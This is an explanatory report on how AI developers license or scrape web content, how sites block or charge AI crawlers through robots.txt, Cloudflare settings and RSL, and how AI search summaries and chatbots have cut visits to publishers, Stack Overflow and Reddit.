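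However, AI developers don't always offer to pay when they fear a lawsuit. CNN tried and failed to reach an agreement with Perplexity in 2025, then sued it in May 2026. An organisation representing nearly all Danish news publishers sued OpenAI in February 2026. The publishers say OpenAI had declined to negotiate seriously.

Google's payments are harder to classify. In December 2025 it began a pilot with publishers including The Guardian and Der Spiegel. Press Gazette believes these agreements involve cash, extended display rights and direct delivery of content, but Google does not present them as licences. Calling them licences could matter in court, because an established licensing market can weaken a fair use defence.

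Some sellers take part of their payment in services or customers. Under its deal with Axios, OpenAI paid for four local newsrooms and gave the staff access to its software. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has a "request a quote" button in ChatGPT, so a user looking for a plumber can become a lead that earns Yelp money. Such deals suit companies with something to sell besides text, which most forums and personal sites don't have.

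### From training to answers

Rob Kelly, who hosts the podcast Media & the Machine, keeps a list of 99 licensing deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of the deals announced in 2024 included training. By Kelly's count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals. The shift away from training may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a contract can include training without emphasising it. News Corp's 2026 contract with Meta, for example, still includes training.

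The direction is plausible, though, for two reasons. Companies are reluctant to build a payment system for training data that a court might soon declare free, according to *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026). Old articles also have many substitutes in training, while answers about current events require new articles every day.

Meta's recent purchases fit this explanation. In November 2026 it was taking its Muse assistant to countries outside the United States, where new users would ask about their own local news, sports and politics. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the publisher of Vogue and Wired had signed a multi-year contract with Meta. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that good product and lifestyle journalism could also support Meta's shopping features. If that is the purpose, Meta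 is buying material for answers that help it sell things, and the effect on the model's general ability is secondary.

Kelly expects developers to keep buying training data. He rejects the idea that training material has run out, because people keep recording more of the world, for example on phones and stadium cameras. But a new recording is a different product from a web page that has been public for ten years.

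### Payment by use

Most early news contracts paid a fixed fee that, as far as is known, did not rise if the developer used the articles more or earned more from them. Some newer contracts pay by use. In March 2026 Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, agreed to supply Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant for payment based on usage. Microsoft's planned marketplace would also pay publishers by use, with its Copilot assistant as the first buyer.

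Payment by use shifts risk to the publisher because, unlike a fixed fee, it varies with how many people use the product, what they ask and which sources the software selects. The publisher usually has to trust the buyer's records of all this. In return, it can earn more as the product grows, and it learns which articles are in demand. Reach's chief executive said one reason for the deal with Amazon was better visibility of how Amazon uses Reach's content.

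The start-up ProRata illustrates the risk of revenue-sharing deals. It makes a search tool that answers only from licensed articles, and it promises half of the revenue to the publishers whose work it uses. It has signed up hundreds of publishers but, as far as Kelly knew, had not yet paid them as of September 2026.

Microsoft pays People Inc, formerly Dotdash Meredith, by use, while a People Inc executive described the company's contract with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". People Inc's "licensing and other" revenue was $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Davies, but this includes money from Apple News, so outsiders can't work out what Meta pays.

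### One licence for many publishers

A developer that wanted permission from every news site would have to sign thousands of contracts. The Internet Licensing Collective, founded in 2025 as the RSL Collective, tries to avoid these transaction costs by offering its members' content under one licence for one price. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, reports that it had about 1,500 media members in 2026, including The Guardian and the Associated Press. Members can exclude some of their content or stay out of a particular licence.

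The collective had no paying customer until November 2026, when Yahoo bought a licence for its AI search engine, Scout. Yahoo pays a single fee tied to revenue, and each publisher's payment depends on how Scout uses that publisher's content (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The percentage rises with revenue, so a small company can start cheaply. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, would not disclose the fee.

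Yahoo's licence shows that a buyer will accept this arrangement, but a secret fee from one search company is weak evidence of what a leading model developer would pay. On the day of the announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics published an estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was a little over $3.5 billion, according to Jia and colleagues. Even on that old figure, Mather's range would be $525 million to $1.2 billion a year, or 10 to 25 times what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. The estimate comes from an economic model, and no known contract for web text comes close to it.

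### Companies that resell scraped pages

Some buyers pay scraping companies for web text without paying the people who wrote it. Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web on a large scale and sell the results to customers including AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and even publishers. Pachal cites an estimate that this market is worth about $1 billion.

The estimate shows that web text is worth paying for once somebody has found it and made it easy for software to use. But it does not show what the text itself is worth, because part of the price covers running crawlers, searching billions of pages and returning the relevant passage in a fraction of a second. The broker would have to pay for all of that even if it also paid the writers. Still, a developer that can buy a newspaper's article from a broker has less need to approach the newspaper.

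### Who gets no deal

Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who worked at Google for over a decade, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher in each country, usually the largest, and that Google signs a few more. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year for training rights, a small fraction of the News Corp fee. Future, a British magazine publisher, called its payment from OpenAI "not financially material".

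Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position. Large publishers can afford lawyers, and small ones mostly want to be discovered, so they may welcome a mention in a chatbot's answer. Medium-sized publishers have neither advantage. Individual bloggers and forum members are even less likely to get a contract, because each person's work is too small a purchase to justify negotiating.

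Money from a deal also doesn't necessarily reach the people who created the material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe 24 major deals in detail and find that only seven compensate the original creators. Two of the seven involve existing text. HarperCollins splits its fee with authors, and Le Monde gives journalists 25 percent of its AI revenue, a share their union helped them obtain. The other five cover music, video and commissioned expert work.

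The remaining 17 deals differ in ways the count doesn't show. The researchers' table marks several as unclear or partial, and one is Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, which has little to do with paying writers. The 17 also include deals with News Corp, whose journalists received salaries for their articles, and Reddit, whose users received nothing for their posts. Reddit had $203 million in data licences by early 2024, according to Jia and colleagues.

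Creators' share of the revenue from AI data deals is certainly small, but too few figures are public to estimate it. Jia and colleagues argue that creators' royalties round to zero. They found $677.3 million in disclosed deals but only one public figure for revenue shared with creators, $2,500. That is exactly an author's half of a HarperCollins fee for one book, so it probably leaves out every other book in the same deal.

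### Why sellers have little say over the price

There are thousands of publishers but only a few buyers. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected. If one newspaper refuses a deal, the developer can often get the same facts from another. Pachal quotes the media analyst Brian Morrissey's view that most content isn't distinctive enough to command a price, because an AI system needs only one enchilada recipe, however good a particular site's recipe is.

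Sellers also have little reason to refuse a low offer. A publisher has already paid for its archive, and one buyer's use of the text doesn't prevent another's, so a licence costs almost nothing to grant. Kelly calls News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI "gravy" and thinks it could exceed the profit of most News Corp publications. But a publisher may be better off accepting even a tenth as much than getting nothing, while the buyer can often keep using its old copies until the courts decide.

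A publisher that knows what others have paid can bargain better. The New York Times had a $100 million arrangement with Google before it sued OpenAI, and Kelly thinks this gave it an idea of what its work was worth. Most publishers have no such benchmark, because confidentiality clauses and private talks keep prices secret.

Reddit should be among the stronger sellers, since no other company can license its nearly 20 years of conversation. It announced the Google deal on the day it filed to go public, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), and investors came to expect more. In the summer of 2026 its shares fell 21 percent after it announced no new data licences, although its quarterly revenue had risen 61 percent to $805 million, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Google's reported fee comes to $15 million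 a quarter, less than 2 percent of that revenue, so investors were reacting mainly to the prospects for future licensing income.

That summer Reddit also discussed ending Google's access to its posts for AI, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Google's AI summaries were keeping readers on the results page, which made the old terms less attractive to Reddit. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that in October Reddit announced a test that would require visitors to log in, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its pages. Even a seller as large as Reddit can't expect a high price for its posts while developers can take them without asking.

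## How do websites block or charge AI crawlers?

A website can charge for a page only if it can refuse to send it. Many sites only ask crawlers to stay away, which costs nothing but doesn't stop a crawler whose operator ignores the request. Some sites now refuse to send crawlers the page, or send it only for a fee.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

A robots.txt file contains groups of rules. Each group starts with the name of a crawler, or an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. OpenAI uses the name GPTBot for collecting training data, OAI-SearchBot for indexing pages for search, and ChatGPT-User for fetching a page at a user's request. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but not in OpenAI's training data can therefore publish this:

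```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Anthropic divides its crawlers in the same way. Google-Extended is a name in the file with no crawler of its own. A site can disallow it to refuse some uses of its pages in Google's generative models, and Googlebot, Google's search crawler, will still visit.

Site owners have to know a crawler's name to write rules for it in robots.txt. A crawler without its own rules follows the site's general rules, and if there are none, it may crawl the whole site. A new developer's crawler is therefore allowed by default unless the site has banned every crawler it doesn't name.

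It would be simpler to state which uses are allowed. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a robots.txt line for this purpose. The line "search=yes, ai-train=no" allows search but not training. A third category covers the use of a page as input for an AI answer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was working on a similar vocabulary in October 2025, according to lawyer Jo Levy's article *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web* (Financier Worldwide, 2025).

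### How much of the web objects

The most thorough audit of these preferences is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. The paper examines the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets. Its sample includes the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each dataset (about 3,950 in total after removing duplicates) and a random selection of 10,000 sites that appeared in all three. The researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

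A site's tokens counted as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one AI developer or web archive from the entire site. About 1 percent of the tokens in the three datasets were restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 percent in April 2024. For the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the dataset. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

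The jump began just after OpenAI and Google announced the names GPTBot and Google-Extended in 2023. Some site owners may have objected earlier but had no name to list in robots.txt.

The measure also overstates what any one developer lost, because a site that blocked only OpenAI counts as restricted. Among C4's largest sites, the restrictions covered 25.9 percent of tokens for OpenAI, 13.3 percent for Anthropic, 9.8 percent for Google's AI products and 4.1 percent for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think many owners didn't know about the less famous crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date. About 4.5 percent of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

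Websites' terms of service often contradicted their robots.txt files. About 35 percent of the tokens from C4's largest sites came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt didn't restrict AI crawlers. Another 20 percent came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt but no matching terms. These mismatches arise partly because terms can make distinctions that robots.txt can't, such as allowing only non-commercial use. Crawlers read robots.txt but in practice mostly ignore the terms, so a developer can comply with robots.txt and still do what a site's terms forbid.

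Later surveys count sites, not tokens, so they can't update the audit's main figures. Daniliants' *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking* summarises Cloudflare's figures for popular sites in 2025, and SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Cloudflare scan. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the settings Cloudflare's customers have chosen. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies on 7 October 2026 for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*.

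| Sites examined | Block AI training | Block AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites with a robots.txt, 2025 | 7.8% (GPTBot) | – |
| 4,261 robots.txt files, October 2026 | 12.8% (GPTBot) | 6.5% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| Cloudflare's customers, September 2026 | 17% | Under 1% |
| 569 start-ups, October 2026 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

If the first two samples are comparable, blocking of GPTBot has become noticeably more common. The start-ups block much less, probably because their pages are mostly marketing and documentation that they want people to find. 82 percent of their sites didn't name any AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, warn against applying their results to publishers.

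### Whether crawlers obey

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging crawlers, publishes the most widely quoted figures on compliance with robots.txt. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the share of AI bот requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025. The share reached 30 percent by the last quarter of 2025, according to Digiday.

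TollBit benefits when publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work, and academic findings are less alarming. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. But in a controlled experiment that Mehri and colleagues cite, bots complied less as the rules became stricter.

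The parties also disagree about what counts as a violation. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT-User opens a page because a user asked a question, and in December 2025 it removed a commitment to follow the file from its description of that crawler. Perplexity takes the same view of its user-requested visits, and according to Google's documentation, such fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. PPC Land reports that Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file.

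TollBit's rising figure may therefore partly reflect chatbots opening more pages for their users, and it doesn't measure how many forbidden pages ended up in training sets. Behavior also varies widely among bots. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that in TollBit's data on European sites for the first half of 2026, some page-fetching agents visited forbidden addresses on about half of the sites that named them, and others on fewer than 15 percent.

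### Refusing to send the page

Many websites use a content delivery network, a company whose servers receive visitors' requests and send out the site's pages. Cloudflare is one of the largest. Because every request reaches its servers first, it can identify a crawler and return an error code instead of the page. According to SEOmator, 23.8 percent of crawler requests in Cloudflare's data received error code 403 ("forbidden") in September 2026.

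This kind of blocking seems to work against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. Traffic from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell 71 percent in a year after Cloudflare gave its customers a one-click block, though ByteDance may have had other reasons to crawl less.

The hardest crawlers to block are those that collect pages for both search and AI training, such as Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot. A site that blocks them to avoid training also disappears from search. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has offered its customers four settings for training crawlers.

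| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Refused | Admitted, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Refused on those pages | Refused on those pages |
| Block | Refused | Refused |

In July, Cloudflare had planned to shut the three mixed crawlers out of every site that blocked training. It dropped the plan and switched customers' existing blocks to the second setting. Rijo points out that the three companies therefore still receive the page, and Cloudflare has to rely on them not to train on it. Microsoft doesn't expect to honour the new instruction until early 2027.

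The second setting also covers training only. Cloudflare (2026) defines a search crawler as one that indexes pages to answer questions about them later, which can include AI-written answers. The setting therefore does little for a publisher that objects to AI because those answers reduce its visits. Under the stricter Block setting, the publisher would lose the visits it still gets from search, which hardly any sites are willing to accept.

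### Charging for each visit

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler instead of admitting it for free or blocking it. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* and its launch announcement describe how pay per crawl works.

1. The owner sets a price for the site.
2. The developer sets its crawler up to sign every request cryptographically, so that Cloudflare can verify who is asking, and connects a payment account.
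3. The crawler asks for a page. Cloudflare replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and the price, for example $0.01.
4. The crawler asks again and offers exactly that price. It can also name a maximum price in its first request and skip the refusal. If the owner's price is lower than the maximum, the developer pays only the owner's price.
5. Cloudflare sends the page with a confirmation of the charge, adds the amount to the developer's bill and handles the payment to the owner.

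The one-cent price is an example from the documentation, not a market rate, but it gives an idea of the sums involved. A page is about 1,750 tokens long, based on Epoch AI's estimate. At one cent a page, a million tokens would cost $5.71, nearly seven times the break-even price for a model with 100 billion parameters. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost $86 million if the developer used every page it bought. If it kept only an eighth of the pages, as the RefinedWeb team did, they would cost nearly $700 million.

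A leading developer could pay one cent per page, but the owner of a 500-page site would earn only $5 each time a developer crawled all of it. For most small sites, pay per crawl is therefore mainly a way to refuse access to AI crawlers.

Charging for each visit is also crude, because the developer pays the same for a contact page as for a long investigation, whether it uses the page a million times or never. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced Pay Per Use, which instead pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). This suits retrieval, where software can record which pages it fetched for an answer. It is much harder to apply to training, because nobody can reliably trace an answer to one page among billions.

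TollBit runs a paywall for bots. The number of bots reaching it rose by about 360 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many paid.

### Common terms for many sites

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard for publishing licence terms that software can read. A site can use it to demand credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time an AI answer uses its content. The standard appeared in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Quora and Yahoo. By the release of version 1.0 on 10 December, more than 1,500 media organisations, brands and technology companies had endorsed it, according to the RSL Collective (2025).

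RSL lets websites state a price to thousands of AI developers at once, but it can't make any of them pay. TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) said at the launch that its success depended on AI companies adopting it. The collective that sells licences for its members got its first customer, Yahoo, more than a year later. A site can combine RSL with a network block that denies pages to crawlers whose operators haven't accepted the terms.

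A coalition of news publishers is trying to set common terms for how AI developers use pages they have obtained. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including The New York Times and Agence France-Presse (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

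SPUR doesn't sell licences, and its members still make their own deals. Its first standard, published that month, sets out how an AI company should record each time its product retrieves, uses in an answer, cites or displays an article, and how it should send those records to the publisher. Because the AI company produces the records, the standard is most useful to publishers that already have a contract or enough bargaining power to get one.

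### Copies outside the owner's control

Besides the old copies in Common Crawl's archive, search engines hold copies of their own and display parts of them to anyone who searches.

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies it accused of scraping, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in a federal court in New York. The complaint alleges that the three companies collected Reddit posts from Google's search results on a huge scale and that Perplexity used data collected this way. Reddit says it put up a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's product showed its contents within hours. Perplexity replied that it summarises and cites public discussions and doesn't train models on them.

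Reddit's users own the copyright in most of what they post, so Reddit relied mainly on a US law against bypassing the technical measures that protect copyrighted works. But those measures were largely Google's, which makes Reddit's case harder. Reddit wants Google to show its posts in search results, and Google has paid it for AI use of them, but Reddit also wants to stop other companies from collecting the same posts from the results page. If Reddit wins, a site that sells access could have a claim against companies that take its text from a search engine. If it loses, any text that a site lets a search engine display will be hard to sell exclusively.

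### Paywalls and logins

A paywall or login is a stronger barrier if the site's server withholds the text until the visitor pays or logs in. The largest sites had more to sell and more subscribers, and the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6 percent of them, compared with only 1.6 percent of the random sample.

A login also helps a site in a dispute, because everyone with an account has agreed to its terms. Levy notes that a US court refused to hold a scraper liable for breaking a site's terms when the scraper had collected public pages without logging in. In October 2026, Reddit announced a test of compulsory logins, which would give it more contractual control over scrapers.

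Search engines can index less of a site that puts its pages behind a paywall, and those pages are no longer publicly available web content. Levy quotes the chief executive of the fact-checking site Snopes, who said that "the whole Internet behind a paywall isn't good for anyone" but feared that publishers would have to sell subscriptions.

### Archives, researchers and small developers

Blocking often affects people who have nothing to do with commercial AI. Longpre and colleagues found that many site owners, tired of listing AI crawlers one by one, had banned all crawlers. Among C4's largest sites, 32 percent of those that restricted at least one organisation in the audit restricted the Internet Archive, and 83 percent restricted Common Crawl.

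Some publishers block web archives deliberately, because an archive that gives its copies to everyone also gives them to AI developers. A publisher can't keep its pages out of training sets while leaving them in Common Crawl. But researchers in many fields also use Common Crawl, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it. When a news site excludes the Internet Archive, historians and reporters may lose the record of what the site published and later changed.

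Levy's article in Financier Worldwide also lists non-profits that monitor hate speech or help prevent human trafficking, and small businesses that track competitors' prices, among those that depend on scraping. She argues that restrictions can also block access to material that the site has no claim to, such as facts about products, or posts whose authors want them to circulate freely. Levy defends scraping and says little about the costs to publishers, but these groups do need pages that they could rarely afford to license.

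Fees would be hardest for nonprofits, universities and new developers to afford. At one cent a page, Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl of 2.2 billion pages would have cost $22 million, nearly 90 times what OpenAI gave it in 2023. A university that needed 100 million pages would pay $1 million. A new developer would face the same prices without having the pages that its older rivals had already copied for free.

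Owners could spare some of these users by charging according to purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommend a vocabulary that would let a site permit search, archiving or non-commercial research and refuse other uses. But if a site permitted archiving and the archive gave copies to anyone who asked, the content could still be used for purposes the site had refused. An archive could limit bulk downloads to approved researchers, but it would have to decide who qualifies, and Common Crawl was founded so that small users would not need that kind of approval.

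## What happens to the people and sites that produce the content?

For about two decades, most website owners let search engines copy their pages for free because the engines sent them visitors. A results page showed little more than a title, so anyone who wanted to read further had to open the site. The owner could then show the visitor ads, sell a subscription, ask for a donation or recruit a contributor. Belson and Rhea report in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that search crawlers used to scan a site at most a couple of times for each visitor they sent.

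AI answers reduce visits to websites because people can learn what a page says without opening it. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe a possible outcome in which site owners who no longer get visitors stop writing, leaving AI developers with nothing new to train on.

A site can lose visitors because a model answers from what it learned in training, or because a search engine or chatbot retrieves the page and summarises it. It can also lose them to a tool that would have been just as useful if its developer had never copied the site. Similarly, a freelance copywriter can lose clients to a chatbot trained on other people's advertisements. Payment for training makes the most sense where a model learned something from a site that it couldn't have learned elsewhere, because otherwise the site would lose the same visitors even if the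 developer had left it out of the training data.

### Pages crawled for each visit

Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio for each company. The ratio is the number of pages the company's crawlers request, divided by the number of visits for which the browser reports one of the company's sites as the referrer. The table's 2025 ratios come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), and its 2026 ratios come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data.

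| Pages crawled per visit | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 41 | – | – | 39 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent fell after it added web search with clickable sources to its chatbot, Claude, in March 2025. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than the traffic it sent. Mistral's changed the most. It sent ten visitors for every page it crawled in one week of June 2025, but none that Cloudflare could count from August to October 2026.

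Cloudflare's crawl-to-referral ratios probably make the exchange look worse for websites than it is. Phone and desktop apps often send no referrer, so Cloudflare misses those visits. OpenAI's October figure is too high for a similar reason. On SEOmator's site, visits from ChatGPT rose 48 percent between September and October, but the share that arrived with a referrer fell from about half to almost none. The ratios also depend on the dates chosen. Search Engine Journal found seven different ratios for Anthropic attributed to Cloudflare, ranging from 2,237 to 70,900 and published within about 13 months.

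A training crawler can't send visitors to the sites it crawls, so a company collecting a large training set will have a high ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred, even if its chatbot shows many links. The ratio also doesn't measure how many visits a site has lost, because it depends on how much the company crawls. Google's ratio was the same in October 2026 as in January 2025, although its AI summaries were keeping many people from clicking through to sites.

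Google still matters far more to most sites than any chatbot does. In October 2026 it sent 91 percent of the referrals that Cloudflare counted, while Claude sent 0.4 percent and ChatGPT 0.17 percent. The ChatGPT figure is too low because some visits from ChatGPT arrive without a referrer.

### When the search engine gives the answer

In May 2024 Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 15 percent of their visits to pages without an Overview and 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 percent of visits to pages with one.

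The gap remained after the team allowed for the length and form of each query and for individual habits. But questions are more likely than other searches to produce an Overview, and people may click less after a question with a short answer, even without an Overview. The team collected the results pages ten days to six weeks after the searches, so some may differ from what people saw.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems with a randomised experiment. In early 2026 they had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up. When a search triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results on average, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose extension hid it. Agarwal (2026) gives the drop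 as 39.8 percent in a later summary of the study. Overviews appeared on 42 percent of searches, so websites lost about one click for every ten searches.

Although websites lost visitors, people made just as many Google searches and clicked on just as many advertisements with AI Overviews as without them. People who saw no Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. Google says the clicks it still sends to websites are worth more because the people who make them are more interested. To make up for the lost visits, each remaining click would have to be worth about 60 percent more to the site.

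The summary on the results page causes this loss of clicks, and Google could write most of these summaries by retrieving pages its model was never trained on. A publisher that sold only training rights would therefore be paid but would not recover any of the lost clicks.

The effect on Wikipedia seems to be smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google had not yet introduced Overviews in Germany. After the US launch, average search visits per article fell by 16 percent in English and 11 percent in German, so Overviews can't explain the whole fall in English. After accounting for changes that affected both languages, they estimated that Overviews reduced search visits to the English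 articles by 5.45 percent. A similar comparison with French gave 4.82 percent. They estimated that English Wikipedia lost roughly 100 million search visits a month. Readers who saw Overviews probably cut their visits by more than 5 percent, because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

### When people ask a chatbot instead

Chatbots send even fewer people to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examines US households' browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 and finds that people went on to another website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 percent of Google queries. The gap is partly due to people using ChatGPT for many tasks that never required a website, such as drafting a letter. Ad-funded sites also got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and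 technical sites got a larger share.

ChatGPT also reduces ordinary searching. Households that started using it made more searches at first, but after 20 to 30 weeks their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39 percent of the earlier average, relative to households that started later. Either the chatbot in general or its web search could have caused this. To separate the two, Shi and colleagues compared existing ChatGPT users with people who had used Google's Gemini, before and after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. On average, the ChatGPT users made about as many ordinary searches as before. Only households that had searched relatively little cut back, by 36 percent.

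The general chatbot therefore seems to take more searches away from search engines than its retrieval feature does, although the two comparisons involve different households. If so, even a fee for every retrieved page would not compensate websites for many of the visits they lose. The balance may have changed since then. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google.

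### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The decline started well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Annual questions fell from 2.2 million in 2016 to 1.3 million in 2022, and many people thought the moderators were hostile to newcomers. In 2025, users posted only 109,000 questions.

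del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's part in this. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The others were mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was still poor at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 16 percent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 percent within six months.

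Easy questions declined fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easy questions declined mainly in topics that already had many posts on the site. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found a similar pattern in the first months after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Questions on familiar combinations of topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9 percent.

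The decline in questions on Stack Overflow is some of the best evidence that training itself harms the sites that supply the text. ChatGPT had no web search when the decline sped up, so it must have answered from its training, and Stack Overflow lost the most questions on the topics where it had supplied AI developers with the most text. But popular programming languages also have plenty of manuals, tutorials and published code, so a model trained without Stack Overflow might still have been able to answer the easy questions.

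OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content, but the number of new questions on the site fell by another 73 percent the following year. The agreement could provide income for Stack Overflow, but it gave programmers no new reason to ask questions in public.

People seem to have kept asking for advice on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants, over the same six calendar months before and after the release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. AI-written posts were not hiding a drop in posts by people, since by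 2024 and 2025 their share had grown only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found differences between types of community that were as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18 percent a year. Ibrahim and Zaki think long-running trends like this could also explain the published results for Stack Overflow.

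They are right to be wary of estimates of 8 or 14 percent. But they tested earlier dates only on Reddit, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues accounted for existing trends on each site they studied. An existing trend also doesn't easily explain why Stack Overflow lost 92 percent of its annual questions between 2022 and 2025, after losing about 40 percent in the six years before. The main Reddit result covers only the first six months, when far fewer people used chatbots.

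### News and other publishers

The evidence on news sites is less clear, because a publisher's traffic also depends on events, paywalls and changes to Google's rankings. Google's referrals to a group of news sites on Cloudflare's network were 9 percent lower in March 2025 than in January, and 15 percent lower in April. Cloudflare points out that traffic normally falls only in summer and that Google was expanding Overviews at the time. But January's traffic may have been unusually high because a new US president took office that month.

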